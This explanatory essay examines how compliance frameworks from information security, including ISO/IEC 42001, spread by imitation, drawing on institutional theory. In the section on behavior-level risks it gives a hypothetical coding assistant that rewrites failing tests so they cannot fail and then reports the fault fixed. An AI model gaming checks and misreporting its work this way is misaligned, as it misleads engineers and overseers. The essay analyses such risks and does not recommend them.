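# How compliance frameworks spread by imitation and lose touch with the risks they target, from information security to AI

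## What compliance frameworks are and how security frameworks were extended to AI

A compliance framework is a published set of requirements that an organization adopts to show that it manages a risk. Most of the requirements are controls, which are single measures such as an access rule, a log or a review. Information security has had such frameworks since the 1990s. The two that dominate the software industry are ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, and SOC 2, a type of report that accountants write on companies that handle other companies' data. Since 2023, standards bodies, governments and AI developers have published frameworks for AI, and the best-known standard among them has the same form as ISO/IEC 27001.

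Outsiders can rarely see whether a company manages a risk well, so they rely on someone who has looked. In certification, which the ISO standards use, an outside body inspects the company and certifies that it meets the standard. In attestation, which SOC 2 uses, an accountant examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on them in a report. In both cases the outsider learns that the controls exist and that people follow them. This doesn't establish that the controls lower the risk, and sociologists of organizations have argued since 1977 that a company can follow its controls without lowering the risk.

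### One company's certificate

Auditdata, a Copenhagen company that makes software for hearing clinics, obtained a certificate in April 2026 for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It is a management-system standard, so it prescribes how an organization sets policies, assesses risks and reviews itself, but not what results it must achieve. The published certificate lists its scope and dates (Auditdata, 2026). The steps to certification follow much the same order for every ISO management-system standard.

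The company first chooses the scope, the part of its activity that the certificate will cover. Auditdata chose its use of AI in developing, running and improving its products, in consulting, and in internal work. A scope can cover far less than the whole company. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced for the same standard in November 2024 covered four named services.

The company then does a risk assessment. It lists what could go wrong within the scope, estimates how likely and how bad each item is, and decides which ones to treat. A firm like Auditdata might write down that a coding assistant could introduce a faulty calculation into a hearing test, or that staff could paste patient records into a public chatbot. The company has to come up with this list itself. The standard also doesn't set how much risk is too much. Dhiman (2026) observes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*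 that it leaves the meaning of "high" or "unacceptable" risk to context, contract or law.

The company chooses controls for the risks it means to treat and compares them with the 38 listed in an annex to the standard. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which records which of the 38 apply and why the company left out any others. Auditdata dated the second version of its statement 12 March 2026, three weeks before the auditor's visit. The certificate cites the statement by version and date but doesn't list the exclusions, so a buyer who wants to see them has to ask for the statement. In *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on compliance claims, advises buyers to request the statement.

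The controls also have to leave evidence. If the policy is that a manager approves every new AI tool, there should be a dated form for each tool with a manager's name on it. Training records, meeting minutes and internal audit reports serve the same purpose. Much of the work of preparing for certification is producing records like these, because an auditor who visits for a few days can check little that isn't written down.

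The audit has two stages, as it does for ISO/IEC 27001. The auditor first reads the documents to see whether the company is ready, then interviews staff and compares a sample of the records with the policies. If a company approved sixty tools in a year, the auditor might ask for the forms for eight of them. If two of the eight lack a signature, the auditor writes up a nonconformity and the company has to correct it. Sampling keeps audits affordable and works well for checking facts that are on record, such as whether an approval took place. It is less useful for judging whether the manager was right to approve the tool.

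Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to certify. Auditdata's auditor was on site on 2 April 2026, and the decision followed on 9 April. Certificates typically run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year when the auditor returns to check a smaller selection. Auditdata's first is due by 9 April 2027. AWS reported in November 2025 that its first surveillance audit had ended with no findings. A holder may not label its product as certified, and Auditdata's certificate includes the statement that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services."

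ISO writes standards but does not inspect anyone, according to CEPA, a policy institute. Private certification bodies inspect companies and charge them a fee, and national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check whether the certification bodies are competent. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management, came out in December 2023, but the companion standard for its certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, did not follow until July 2025. ISO (2025) describes the companion as adding requirements to the general ones for certifiers of any management system. Tesseract Academy counts about nineteen months in which companies could buy AI management certificates while no published rule defined a competent certifier for AI management. AWS's certificate dates from that period. The general rules still applied, so such a certificate isn't worthless, but the assurance behind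 it differs from the assurance behind one issued today.

### Where SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 came from

SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing. When a company hands its payroll to a contractor, the company's auditor still needs to know whether the payroll figures are sound, but it would be wasteful for every client's auditor to visit the same contractor. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, under which one accountant examines the contractor and writes a report that all the clients' auditors can use. The statement covered controls that affect financial reporting. During the 2000s, however, data centers and software hosts began showing these reports to customers as proof of security, though accountants had not designed them for that purpose. In 2011 the institute created a separate report for security, SOC 2, and kept the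 financial one as SOC 1.

For a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a company against criteria in up to five categories (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy). Only security is compulsory. The company describes its own system and controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant tests samples from a period of several months and lists the exceptions, so a careful reader learns more from it than from a one-page certificate. Strictly speaking, no company is "SOC 2 certified," though the phrase is common in marketing.

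ISO/IEC 27001, a standard that companies around the world adopt, descends partly from one company's own rules. In the early 1990s, the British Department of Trade and Industry assembled a code of good security practice, drawing on an internal manual that the oil company Shell had donated. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued the code as BS 7799 in 1995. A code of advice is hard to audit, and in 1998 BSI added a second part that set out management-system requirements an auditor could check one by one. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, adopted that second part in 2005 as ISO/IEC 27001.

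Buyers ask for these documents so that they don't have to investigate each supplier themselves. Without them, a bank that rents software from two hundred vendors would have to send each one a questionnaire and judge the answers, and each vendor would have to fill in a different questionnaire for every customer. One audit with a result that anyone can read saves both sides this work. AI suppliers now face the same demand. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that cloud customers ask new vendors for proof of ISO/IEC 42001.

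In a press release published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026), Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology provider, announced that it had added ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing ISO 27001 and SOC 2 frameworks, and that clients could now "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one." This is advertising, and a prudent client would still ask questions, but it shows what the company believes certification gives it. If clients accept the offer, the certificate replaces their own examination of the product, and they depend heavily on what the auditor examined.

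### How the same clauses came to cover AI

ISO has issued management-system standards for quality (ISO 9001), for the environment (ISO 14001), for information security and for much else. Companies that held several certificates used to struggle with standards that put similar demands in a different order and in different words. In 2012 ISO therefore adopted a common template, now called the Harmonized Structure, for all of them. Clauses 1 to 3 are preliminaries, and the requirements stand in the other seven:

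| Clause | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out who has a stake in its conduct, and set the scope |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt a policy and assign responsibility |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks, choose how to treat them, set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide staff, training and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and keep the records |
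| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure, run internal audits, hold a management review |
| 10. Improvement | Correct what went wrong and adjust the system |

The headings don't mention computers, so the template can be used for any subject. The drafters of ISO/IEC 42001 used it for AI, writing "AI policy" where the security standard has an information security policy and giving the new standard its own annex of controls. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, correctly describes the two standards as siblings under a common template, neither derived from the other.

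The difference hardly matters in practice for a company that already holds the security certificate, since it can keep most of its processes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) mentions document control and the calendar of internal audits among the things such a company can reuse. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a logistics business, built an internal assistant on large language models and wanted an AI management system to go with it. Its staff started by mapping the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 onto the firm's existing management systems, rather than by analysing how the assistant might go wrong. They matched their ISO/IEC 27001 processes for data and cybersecurity to the new clauses and used the comparison to find the areas that still needed attention. This is a sensible way to save work, but it makes the security system the starting point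 and treats AI as whatever that system doesn't already cover.

Some of what was left over is new in substance. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which are the risks that someone reads data they shouldn't, alters it, or makes it unreachable. ISO/IEC 42001 adds an impact assessment, in which the company considers what its AI system may do to individuals, groups and society. Dhiman also notes an annex that catalogs sources of risk specific to AI, such as a model's performance drifting over time. The AI standard therefore directs attention to matters outside security, but the form of the demand stays the same. The company must have assessed the impact and be able to show that it did.

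ISO/IEC 42001 has that limit by design. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* notes that the standard covers how to govern models in a way that an auditor can verify, not how to build them. According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems, and a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the European Union's AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Act presumes conformity only for companies that follow the European standards written for it, which were still in draft, and that ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them.

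### A short chronology

While ISO's committee was at work, other organizations were writing different kinds of frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produced the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that any organization can follow but that has no certificate. AI developers began to publish frontier safety frameworks, their own policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The frontier frameworks came from people who worried about the models themselves, and they draw less on the ISO tradition.

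| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | NIST releases the AI Risk Management Framework (Dhiman) |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework |
| 18 December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 (*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*); OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework on the same day |
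| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST adds a profile for generative AI (Dhiman) |
| 24 September 2024 | The American accreditation body ANAB grants its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (Tesseract Academy) |
| 7 July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for certifiers (Tesseract Academy) |

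At least twelve companies had a frontier safety framework by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, which wrote the first one, also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as do Microsoft and Google Cloud.

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is uncertain, but every estimate is small. In October 2026, Aventra estimated that fewer than 400 organizations worldwide held one. NovelVista, a training company, gives a figure of about 350 for the middle of the year, citing unnamed industry compilations. The consulting firm BCG (2026) announced in January that it had been among the first 100. All three benefit if the certificate looks exclusive, and the two totals may come from the same compilation, so their agreement is weak evidence. The ISO Survey, a yearly count of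 certificates from accredited bodies, is a better source. It included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition, as Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reported in *ISO Survey 2025* on 12 October 2026.

According to a summary by the certification company GlobalSTD (2025), the survey for 2024 counted 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites. If the estimates for AI are about right, there is one AI certificate for about every 250 in security. The security standard also took time to spread. ISO (2017) counted 27,536 certificates in 2015 and 33,290 in 2016, more than a decade after the standard was published, and warned that the totals vary with the number of certification bodies that report figures. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore still early in its spread, and there has been little time to observe what certified organizations do differently.

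### Risks that lie in the model's behavior

A thief who steals a clerk's password can log in as the clerk and copy the customer records. The software works as its makers intended, but the wrong person is using it. Security controls fit this case closely. A second login step may stop the thief, limits on the clerk's access reduce what the thief can steal, logs record what happened, and the company can cancel the password. These controls all depend on rules about what a user may and may not do, and the thief has broken those rules.

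A behavior-level risk arises from what a model does or enables, even when the systems around it are secure. One such risk is deception, meaning model behavior that leads people to false beliefs about the model's actions, abilities or aims. Suppose a company lets an AI coding assistant repair a program that fails its tests. The assistant rewrites the tests so that they cannot fail, then reports that it has fixed the fault. The engineer who reads the report now believes something false about the program, even though nobody broke in and the log of changes is complete and accurate. Checking the log would help the engineer discover this, but an access rule would not help because the assistant had permission to edit every file it touched.

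The other example is capability misuse, in which a person uses the model's abilities to cause harm, often through ordinary authorized access. A subscriber signs up under their own name, pays, logs in with their own password, and asks for help making a pathogen more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The main obstacles to the subscriber are the model's training to refuse and the filters around it. In tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time.

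The contrast with the password is clear in these examples but less clear in other cases. The three developers' stronger safeguards included tighter security along with limits on use and real-time monitoring, because someone who stole the model could run it without the filters. Logs and access limits also help investigators after a misuse. And a company that does the ISO/IEC 42001 risk assessment for an AI agent "must at least have written down that the system acts," in the words of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which is more than many companies would have done unprompted.

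Everyone in this debate agrees that AI companies need basic security measures, such as protecting passwords. They disagree about what else a company achieves by applying information security controls, or the management system built around them, to AI. Some think this makes the model less likely to deceive people or help someone do harm. Others think it mainly earns the company outsiders' trust and leaves those risks unchanged.

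## The view that organizations copy frameworks to be seen as legitimate

The idea that a framework can earn an organization trust without improving its work draws heavily on research on American schools. Until the 1970s, most sociologists explained departments, job descriptions and written procedures as tools for coordinating people. In their view, larger and more complicated organizations needed more of these tools, and organizations that used them well outcompeted the rest. But researchers who observed organizations kept finding that staff broke the rules, decisions had no effect, and inspections were too vague to correct anything. Coordination could not fully explain why organizations had so much formal structure when it did so little to guide the work.

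Another explanation, from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), is that an organization needs legitimacy, the belief of outsiders that it is run properly, because this brings customers, money and tolerance for mistakes. One way to gain legitimacy is to have the departments, policies and procedures that people expect of a well-run organization.

### Rationalized myths

Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind these expectations rationalized myths. The beliefs are rationalized because they treat a social purpose as a technical problem and set impersonal rules for the correct way to solve it. They are myths because people take these rules for granted, whatever their effect on the work. A myth in this sense may still be true. A procedure may have worked very well where it began, and it becomes a myth once laws, schools and public opinion make it expected everywhere else.

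Hiring is one example. Psychologists developed theories of how to select staff, universities trained people in them, and personnel departments appeared in organizations of every kind. Job applicants, trustees and government agencies tend to trust an employer that follows the recognized procedures. An employer without them looks negligent even if it hires well.

Such a structure can also protect an organization after a failure. Meyer and Rowan observe that companies commission economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, and that managers whose plans have failed can point to the forecasts as proof of prudence. A No Smoking sign protects an employer against a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces it. A certificate could help an AI supplier win a contract and, after an incident, show that it had followed accepted practice.

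From this, Meyer and Rowan derive their main claim about survival, which is that an organization can survive by working efficiently or by conforming. An organization that adopts the accepted structures gains legitimacy, and with it the resources to continue, even if the structures do nothing for its work. Adopting a structure because others expect it, whether or not it helps, is called ceremonial conformity.

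An organization can rely more on conformity when outsiders have trouble judging what it produces. Meyer and Rowan contrast car makers with schools. Customers and governments can inspect each car and reject a bad one, so a car maker has to build cars that work. A defective graduate is much harder to identify, and governments keep funding schools without asking how much each pupil learned. Most organizations fall between these two and have to both conform and produce work that holds up to inspection.

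### Why the structure separates from the daily work

An organization that relies on conformity soon has trouble applying its general rules to particular cases. An official curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room, and a standard treatment may make little sense for a given patient. The rules also come from different sources and contradict one another. If managers enforced all of them strictly, the work would suffer, and if they inspected the work closely, they would create a public record of how often it departs from the rules.

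Meyer and Rowan consider several ways an organization could respond when the structure expected of it doesn't fit its work, and they find a problem with each. If it rejects the expected structure, it loses support. If it cuts itself off from outsiders, it can no longer deal with them when it has to. If it admits that its structure doesn't fit the work, it destroys the belief its support depends on, and if it promises reform, it concedes that the present structure is wrong. The stable solution, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, is to keep the formal structure and let people do the work in their own way. The more exact term is policy-practice decoupling, because what the organization does differs from its policy. In means-ends decoupling, by contrast, people follow the policy faithfully and still miss its goal.

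Decoupling has several signs. Managers leave tasks to professionals and don't check their work. Goals become vague, or describe categories of activity instead of results. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treated and pays little attention to how many it cured. Staff settle practical conflicts among themselves, often against the rules, and the organization highly values those who do this smoothly.

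The arrangement lasts because everyone assumes that everyone else is acting competently and in good faith. Colleagues avoid looking closely and overlook oddities they notice. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and governments similarly accept credentials at face value, because a stable relationship with the organization is easier to maintain than a program of inspection. Inspection implies distrust and may reveal something embarrassing, so Meyer and Rowan expect organizations of this type to keep it to a minimum and make what remains ceremonial.

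None of this requires fraud. Meyer and Rowan think that confidence often makes people work harder to keep things running, and they take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society badly in the long run. On their argument, a framework adopted for legitimacy may still be useful, but its popularity is poor evidence that it is.

### Three pressures toward similarity

Six years later Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, then sociologists at Yale, asked why organizations in the same field grow alike. They defined a field as a recognized area of activity and all the organizations in it, including suppliers, customers and regulators as well as competitors. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000) argued that the state and the professions had become a stronger force for similarity than competition, which was usually thought to make organizations alike by weeding out inefficient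 forms. DiMaggio and Powell called the process isomorphism and divided it into coercive, mimetic and normative kinds.

Coercive isomorphism occurs when an organization depends on others for money, permission or customers and adopts the structure they ask for because refusing would be too damaging. The demand may be a law or a condition of purchase. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) gives the example of buyers that accept only suppliers with an ISO certificate.

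Mimetic isomorphism starts when managers are uncertain which methods would achieve their goal or whether they have achieved it. They look for an organization that seems to be doing well and copy what it does. Copying takes less work than devising a solution, and it is easy to defend later. Consultants speed up the process by recommending the same few models to all their clients.

The normative kind works through the professions. People who trained in the same subject learn the same idea of good practice, reinforce it at the same conferences, and take it from one employer to the next. A security manager who moves from a bank to an AI company will probably bring the bank's way of keeping a risk register, even if no customer demands it and nobody has decided to imitate the bank.

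The three pressures often work together, as they did at WNET, the New York public television station that DiMaggio and Powell knew from their research. Harrison (2024) retells the case in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. The Reagan administration had cut the federal money the station relied on, and the station needed to avoid offending its critics in Washington. It brought in consultants, who advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down organization. WNET ended up looking much like any other broadcaster. The case illustrates how the pressures combine, but not how common they are.

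DiMaggio and Powell also set out a dozen testable hypotheses, and those on uncertainty bear most directly on AI. They predict that an organization will model itself more closely on organizations it perceives as successful the less it understands how its means lead to its ends, and the more ambiguous its goals are. An organization with disputed goals depends heavily on appearances, and copying a respected model lets its managers avoid arguing about what they are trying to achieve. DiMaggio and Powell also predict that organizations grow alike faster in fields with uncertain technology and ambiguous goals. Because organizations choose models by perceived success, they may copy practices that did not cause that success.

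The theory has limits that readers often forget. Powell (2023), in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, began his summary of the theory with its conditions. Fierce competition that selects strongly on performance can by itself make organizations similar. The three pressures matter most where such selection is weak and the field is well structured. In such fields, organizations may converge if they answer to common regulators, if success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or if they are subject to professional projects or certification.

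### Early adopters, late adopters and whom they copy

If organizations adopt a structure for legitimacy, their practical needs should do little to predict which of them adopt it. *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (Tolbert and Zucker, 1983) tested this on American cities between 1880 and 1935, when reformers wanted cities to hire officials by examination instead of by political favor. Where a state required the reform, cities adopted it quickly. Elsewhere it spread slowly. At first, a city's characteristics, such as the make-up of its population, helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, but later they did not. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the reform had become something a proper city was expected to have.

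The conclusion is plausible, but nobody measured legitimacy. Its role was inferred from what the data left unexplained. Late adopters might have had practical reasons that didn't appear in the records, or the reform might have become so cheap and well understood by then that almost any city could benefit from it.

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization Or Conformity?*, came closer to the mechanism by examining what adopters did with the practice. They combined survey answers and archival records for more than 2,700 American hospitals that could adopt total quality management, a program for improving work by measuring it and involving all the staff. Early adopters tended to alter the program to suit their own hospital and gained in efficiency, while later adopters tended to adopt the standard version and gained legitimacy. Early adopters learned how to adapt the program through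 contact with other hospitals, whereas later adopters learned from such contact which version the others had.

This is stronger evidence than the timing of adoption alone, because it links the form of a program to its results. But the hospitals chose when to adopt, and those that moved early may have been better managed to begin with. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion*, also question the neat division between the motives of early and late adopters. They studied the same program in American hospitals and found that economic and social considerations influenced both groups, so a hospital could want both to perform better and to look better. The groups differed more in outlook, with early adopters tending to see an opportunity for gain and late adopters a threat of falling behind.

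Researchers have also studied whom organizations copy. In *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) distinguished three kinds of imitation. In frequency imitation, an organization does what many others do. In trait imitation, it follows organizations with some visible feature, such as size or success. In outcome imitation, it copies practices that seem to have worked for others.

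To tell these apart, Haunschild and Miner studied how companies chose an investment bank to advise them on buying another company. The decision is important, the choice is public, and the price paid gives some indication of how well earlier clients did. They found all three kinds of imitation, each with its own effect. Outcome imitation occurred only when the earlier outcomes were very conspicuous, and otherwise companies relied more on what was common. Uncertainty consistently strengthened frequency imitation, but only some forms of uncertainty strengthened the other two.

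Still and Strang (2009), in a study reviewed by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, followed one elite bank as it looked for practices to copy. The bank chose them from highly prestigious firms and from firms where its own executives had worked.

### Objections

Critics complain that the theory treats organizations as passively absorbing whatever their surroundings expect. The complaint fits many later applications better than it fits the original. Meyer and Rowan write that powerful organizations try to build their own goals and procedures into society's rules, and describe car makers working to influence public opinion, safety standards and liability law in their favor. Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) went further and listed the ways an organization can respond to pressure, from acquiescence through compromise, avoidance and defiance to attempts to manipulate the source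 of the pressure. Shell's part in the origins of ISO/IEC 27001 shows how an influential company can help write the expectations that others later conform to. This changes the account of where frameworks come from but does not affect the argument about decoupling.

Another objection is that imitation may be good judgment. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, point out that designing a structure from scratch is expensive, and so is adopting an unsuitable one. A sensible organization therefore watches what a structure does for similar organizations before deciding whether to risk adopting it. They add that when one organization complies with another that controls its money, the older theory of resource dependence explains the result well enough. Both points weaken any argument that a structure doesn't work merely because organizations copied it. But organizations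 can learn from others only when they can observe the results, and the acquirers Haunschild and Miner studied learned only from conspicuous ones.

The theory also seems to predict more similarity than researchers have found. Boxenbaum and Jonsson note that most studies assume organizations grow more similar, and few test whether they do. The studies that did test it had mixed results. Kraatz and Zajac (1996) found that American colleges came to offer more varied programs as their field matured. Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) found that British public bodies largely complied with the pressures on them but came to resemble one another to a much lesser extent. Organizations can therefore share a widespread practice and still be quite different in other respects.

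Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argues that the forces DiMaggio and Powell described can also keep organizations different. Power produces similarity mainly when existing arrangements are completely discredited and a strong outsider can impose its own model. Differences persist if the outsider doesn't care about similarity or lacks local people to carry out its wishes. Colonial governments, for example, had ample power and deliberately gave their subjects institutions unlike those at home. Similarly, a large customer that requires "some AI governance" from its AI suppliers, without caring which kind, may get many different kinds.

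The most damaging objection is that decoupling, though central to the theory, received little study for a long time, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson report. Many researchers inferred it when an organization adopted a fashionable policy without an obvious need. Tolbert and Zucker also find a contradiction in the original argument. Meyer and Rowan describe an institutionalized structure as one that people take for granted as effective and necessary, and such a belief ought to shape behavior. If staff treat the structure as a front for outsiders, they don't take it for granted, and it is doubtful whether the structure is institutionalized at all. Tolbert and Zucker propose treating institutionalization as a matter of degree, which researchers then have to measure.

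Some researchers have directly measured the gap between policy and practice. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) compared companies' announced plans to buy back their own shares with their actual purchases. Many companies bought little or nothing, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. The comparison was possible because both the announcements and the purchases leave a public record. To study practices inside an organization, a researcher has to ask people, as Mark Zbaracki did in a 1998 study summarized in AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management*. From in-depth interviews at several organizations, Zbaracki concluded that managers heard success stories about total quality management, built their programs on them, and then passed on the favorable parts of their own experience. Each new adopter therefore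 saw a rosier picture than the facts supported, although no one had to lie, and any company that tries to learn from others' experience may be misled in the same way.

Decoupling happens, but neither study shows how common it is among organizations with a compliance framework. Showing that a particular company's framework is decoupled requires comparing its policy with its practice.

DiMaggio and Powell have become fairly relaxed about criticizing their own paper. In the 2023 lecture, under the heading "Friendly Fire," Powell imagined reviewing it as a new submission. He noted that coercive isomorphism sounds much like resource dependence, and that the opening question, why there are so few kinds of organization, made "a catchy hook" but overstated the facts. The paper doesn't cover how a practice loses its standing, though an old practice may have to go before a new one can take hold. It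 also doesn't cover what happens when the three pressures conflict, for instance when two professions disagree about good practice. Powell remarked that nobody would have read the paper if it had dealt with all the complexities, but he added mechanisms that the original had left out, including champions who promote a practice and conveners who set a field's agenda.

### What the theory predicts for AI governance

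An AI supplier resembles Meyer and Rowan's car maker where customers can easily judge its work, and their school where they can't. A customer can find out within days whether a coding assistant writes working code, and will leave if it doesn't. The same customer can hardly find out how often the assistant gives false reports of its own work, and cannot see how much the model would help a stranger working with a pathogen. Competition selects strongly on what customers can see, so by Powell's conditions, the pressures toward conformity should influence how suppliers govern safety much more than how they build products.

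AI developers face both of the uncertainties in DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses. They don't know which controls make a model less likely to deceive people, and "safe" means different things to a hospital that buys software, a regulator and a biosecurity researcher. If safeguards stop someone from making a weapon, there may be no visible result, and a company that has had no incident can't tell whether its controls worked or it was lucky. With few conspicuous results to learn from, companies will probably mostly copy what is common and what prominent firms do. ISO/IEC 42001 fits both patterns because its form is familiar and prominent firms hold the certification.

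If coercion is the main force, adoption should depend more on how much a firm relies on demanding customers than on how dangerous its product is. A small firm selling a harmless scheduling tool to banks would get a certificate before a firm offering a far more capable model to hobbyists. If professional training matters most, the controls should resemble those the people in charge used in earlier jobs. Companies that give AI governance to their security department should then have more access rules and logs than companies that give it to their model researchers. Researchers could test both predictions without examining the inside of a model.

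The studies of early and late adopters are harder to apply. So few organizations hold the AI certificate that all of them are early adopters. If they behave like the first cities and hospitals, they should be adapting the standard to their own problems. But companies had known the standard's form for years from ISO/IEC 27001, and consultants, auditors and customers already knew what to expect. Companies may therefore have behaved like late adopters from the beginning. The exclusions in their Statements of Applicability could help settle this. If companies fitted the standard to their needs, a hospital supplier and a game studio should have different exclusions, for sensible reasons. Near-identical statements from very different companies would point to conformity.

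Predictions about decoupling have to allow for audits. Aventra's promise that clients can skip their own reviews is a good example of confidence replacing inspection. It suits both sides, since the client saves months and the supplier avoids awkward questions. Yet the certificate depends on an audit, and a company that ignores its own approval rule risks a finding. Policy-practice decoupling should therefore be less common among controls that leave a record within the certificate's scope. It should be more common outside that scope, in matters of judgment that a signed form can't show, and in policies whose author alone judges whether the company has kept them.

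A company may copy respected firms to gain legitimacy or because it is sensibly learning from them, so we can't infer its motive from the copying alone. The motive should become clearer when a control turns out to fail. Suppose researchers show publicly that a widely used review does nothing to reveal deceptive behavior in models. A company that adopted the review because it seemed to work would drop or change it, even if customers still asked for it, while a company that wanted legitimacy would keep it until customers and auditors stopped expecting it.

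## The view that borrowed security controls are a sound basis for AI

Copying can also be a company's best option. Suppose a firm of forty people starts selling an AI assistant to hospitals. To design its own controls, it would have to find out how such assistants fail, devise a measure against each failure and test it. It has neither the staff for this nor enough incidents to learn from. Other companies have already done part of this work. If the firm adopts their framework, it gets access rules, logging and incident procedures that thousands of companies have used for years, and it can spend its own effort on what is unusual about its product.

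The firm also gets a vocabulary that its customers and auditors already know. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which owns SOC 2, made this argument about security when it published a guide to examining a company's cybersecurity. Its executive vice president, Susan Coffey, wrote a blog post called "It's Time to Speak the Same Language on Cybersecurity" (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). A buyer can compare two suppliers only if both mean the same thing by "incident" or "access review."

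Shared terms also help people learn from failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that writes a standard for AI agents, proposed common terms for AI incidents to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Its *Response to Consultation* asks that every bank record what failed, what harm followed, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. One bank has too few incidents to learn which controls repeatedly stop losses, but a regulator could see this in records from a hundred banks.

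A common framework can also set a minimum level of precaution. Without one, a careful supplier competes on price with suppliers that skip precautions, and buyers can't tell them apart. Once most suppliers meet the minimum, the framework's owner can raise it for all of them by adding a requirement. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job seekers, compares AI standards to crash-test ratings for cars, to the browser padlock and card-data rules that came before mass online shopping, and to SOC 2 reports for cloud software.

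These comparisons are weaker than they seem. In a crash test, engineers drive a car into a barrier and measure the damage. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant checks whether a company's controls operated, which is more like checking that the factory inspected its welds. If sales grew after the padlock appeared, that is good evidence that shoppers trusted it but weaker evidence that fraud fell. Still, the case for a minimum depends only on the first version being better than nothing and open to improvement.

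### How rational copying can fix an error in place

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents an economic model in which people copy each other for sensible reasons rather than to fit in. They decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private information and sees what earlier people did, but not what those people knew.

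The same reasoning applies to firms deciding whether to adopt a framework that is equally likely to be good or bad. A firm gains if it adopts a good framework and loses the same amount if it adopts a bad one. Each firm's own staff assess the framework and are right with probability 0.7. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose the framework is in fact good. The first firm has only its own assessment, so it adopts with probability 0.7. The second firm sees this and can work out that the first firm's assessment was favorable. If its own is favorable too, it adopts. If its own is unfavorable, the two assessments cancel out and it tosses the coin. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the first firm rejects. After two firms, the possibilities are:

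| What the two firms do | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 0.595 |
| Both reject | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 0.195 |
| They differ | 0.7 × (0.3 × ½) + 0.3 × (0.7 × ½) | 0.21 |

If the first two differ, their assessments must have differed, so the third firm learns nothing from them and starts afresh. If both adopted, the third firm is in a different position. Say its own assessment is unfavorable. Two firms adopt a good framework with probability 0.595 and, by symmetry, a bad one with probability 0.195. An unfavorable assessment has probability 0.3 if the framework is good and 0.7 if it is bad. The chance that the framework is good is therefore

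(0.595 × 0.3) ÷ (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57.

That is better than even, so the third firm adopts against the advice of its own staff. It would also have adopted if they had liked the framework. The fourth firm can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third firm's adoption and faces the same choice, as does every later firm. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, in which each firm does best to follow the others whatever its own information.

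A cascade starts quickly, because each successive pair of firms has only a 0.21 chance of not starting one. After ten firms, the chance that none has begun is about 0.04%. About 25% of cascades are wrong (0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195)), meaning that every later firm rejects a good framework or adopts a bad one.

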